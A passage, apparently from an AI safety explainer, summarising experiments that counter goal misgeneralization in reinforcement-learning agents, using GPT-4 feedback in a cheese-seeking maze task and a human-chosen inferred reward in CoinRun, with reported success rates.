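In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this with the maze agent that looks for cheese. They trained the agent from scratch with the cheese in a region at the top right of the maze, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 10. Two thirds of the way through training, they showed GPT-4 a record of the agent's behaviour and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location always went together.

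The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of its routes. To reduce GPT-4's bias towards whichever route came second, they asked about each pair in both orders. They trained a reward model R on the answers, so that the probability of preferring route 1 to route 2 was

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to the two routes. Finally, they resumed training the agent in the original mazes, with this reward model in place of the game's reward.

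The agent then did better in mazes with randomly placed cheese for seven of the region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. GPT-4 helped even though it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. It was 77% accurate at judging whether a given route reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing.

There was no improvement at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same corner and the two cues matched perfectly. The reward model may well have distinguished the cheese from the corner, but the agent was trained again in mazes where reaching one meant reaching the other. Even a perfect reward model can't correct an agent that trains only on routes where both goals deserve the same reward. At larger sizes the cheese was sometimes outside the corner, so the reward model could reward the two goals differently.

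The method in *CoinRun* avoids this problem by continuing to train the agent on new, crossed levels, without using the game's reward there. An algorithm inferred two possible reward functions from the original levels and an unlabelled sample of the new ones, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person looked at an example image for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps with that reward function.

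It collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary trained agent and 55.5% for a simple routine that always moved right. (The 55.5% given earlier for a standard agent is actually this routine's score.) An agent that pursued the average of both reward functions, with no human choice, reached 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. The human made a single choice between two pictures. A pretrained model that recognises coins could presumably make that choice instead, provided someone tells it that the coin is the goal.
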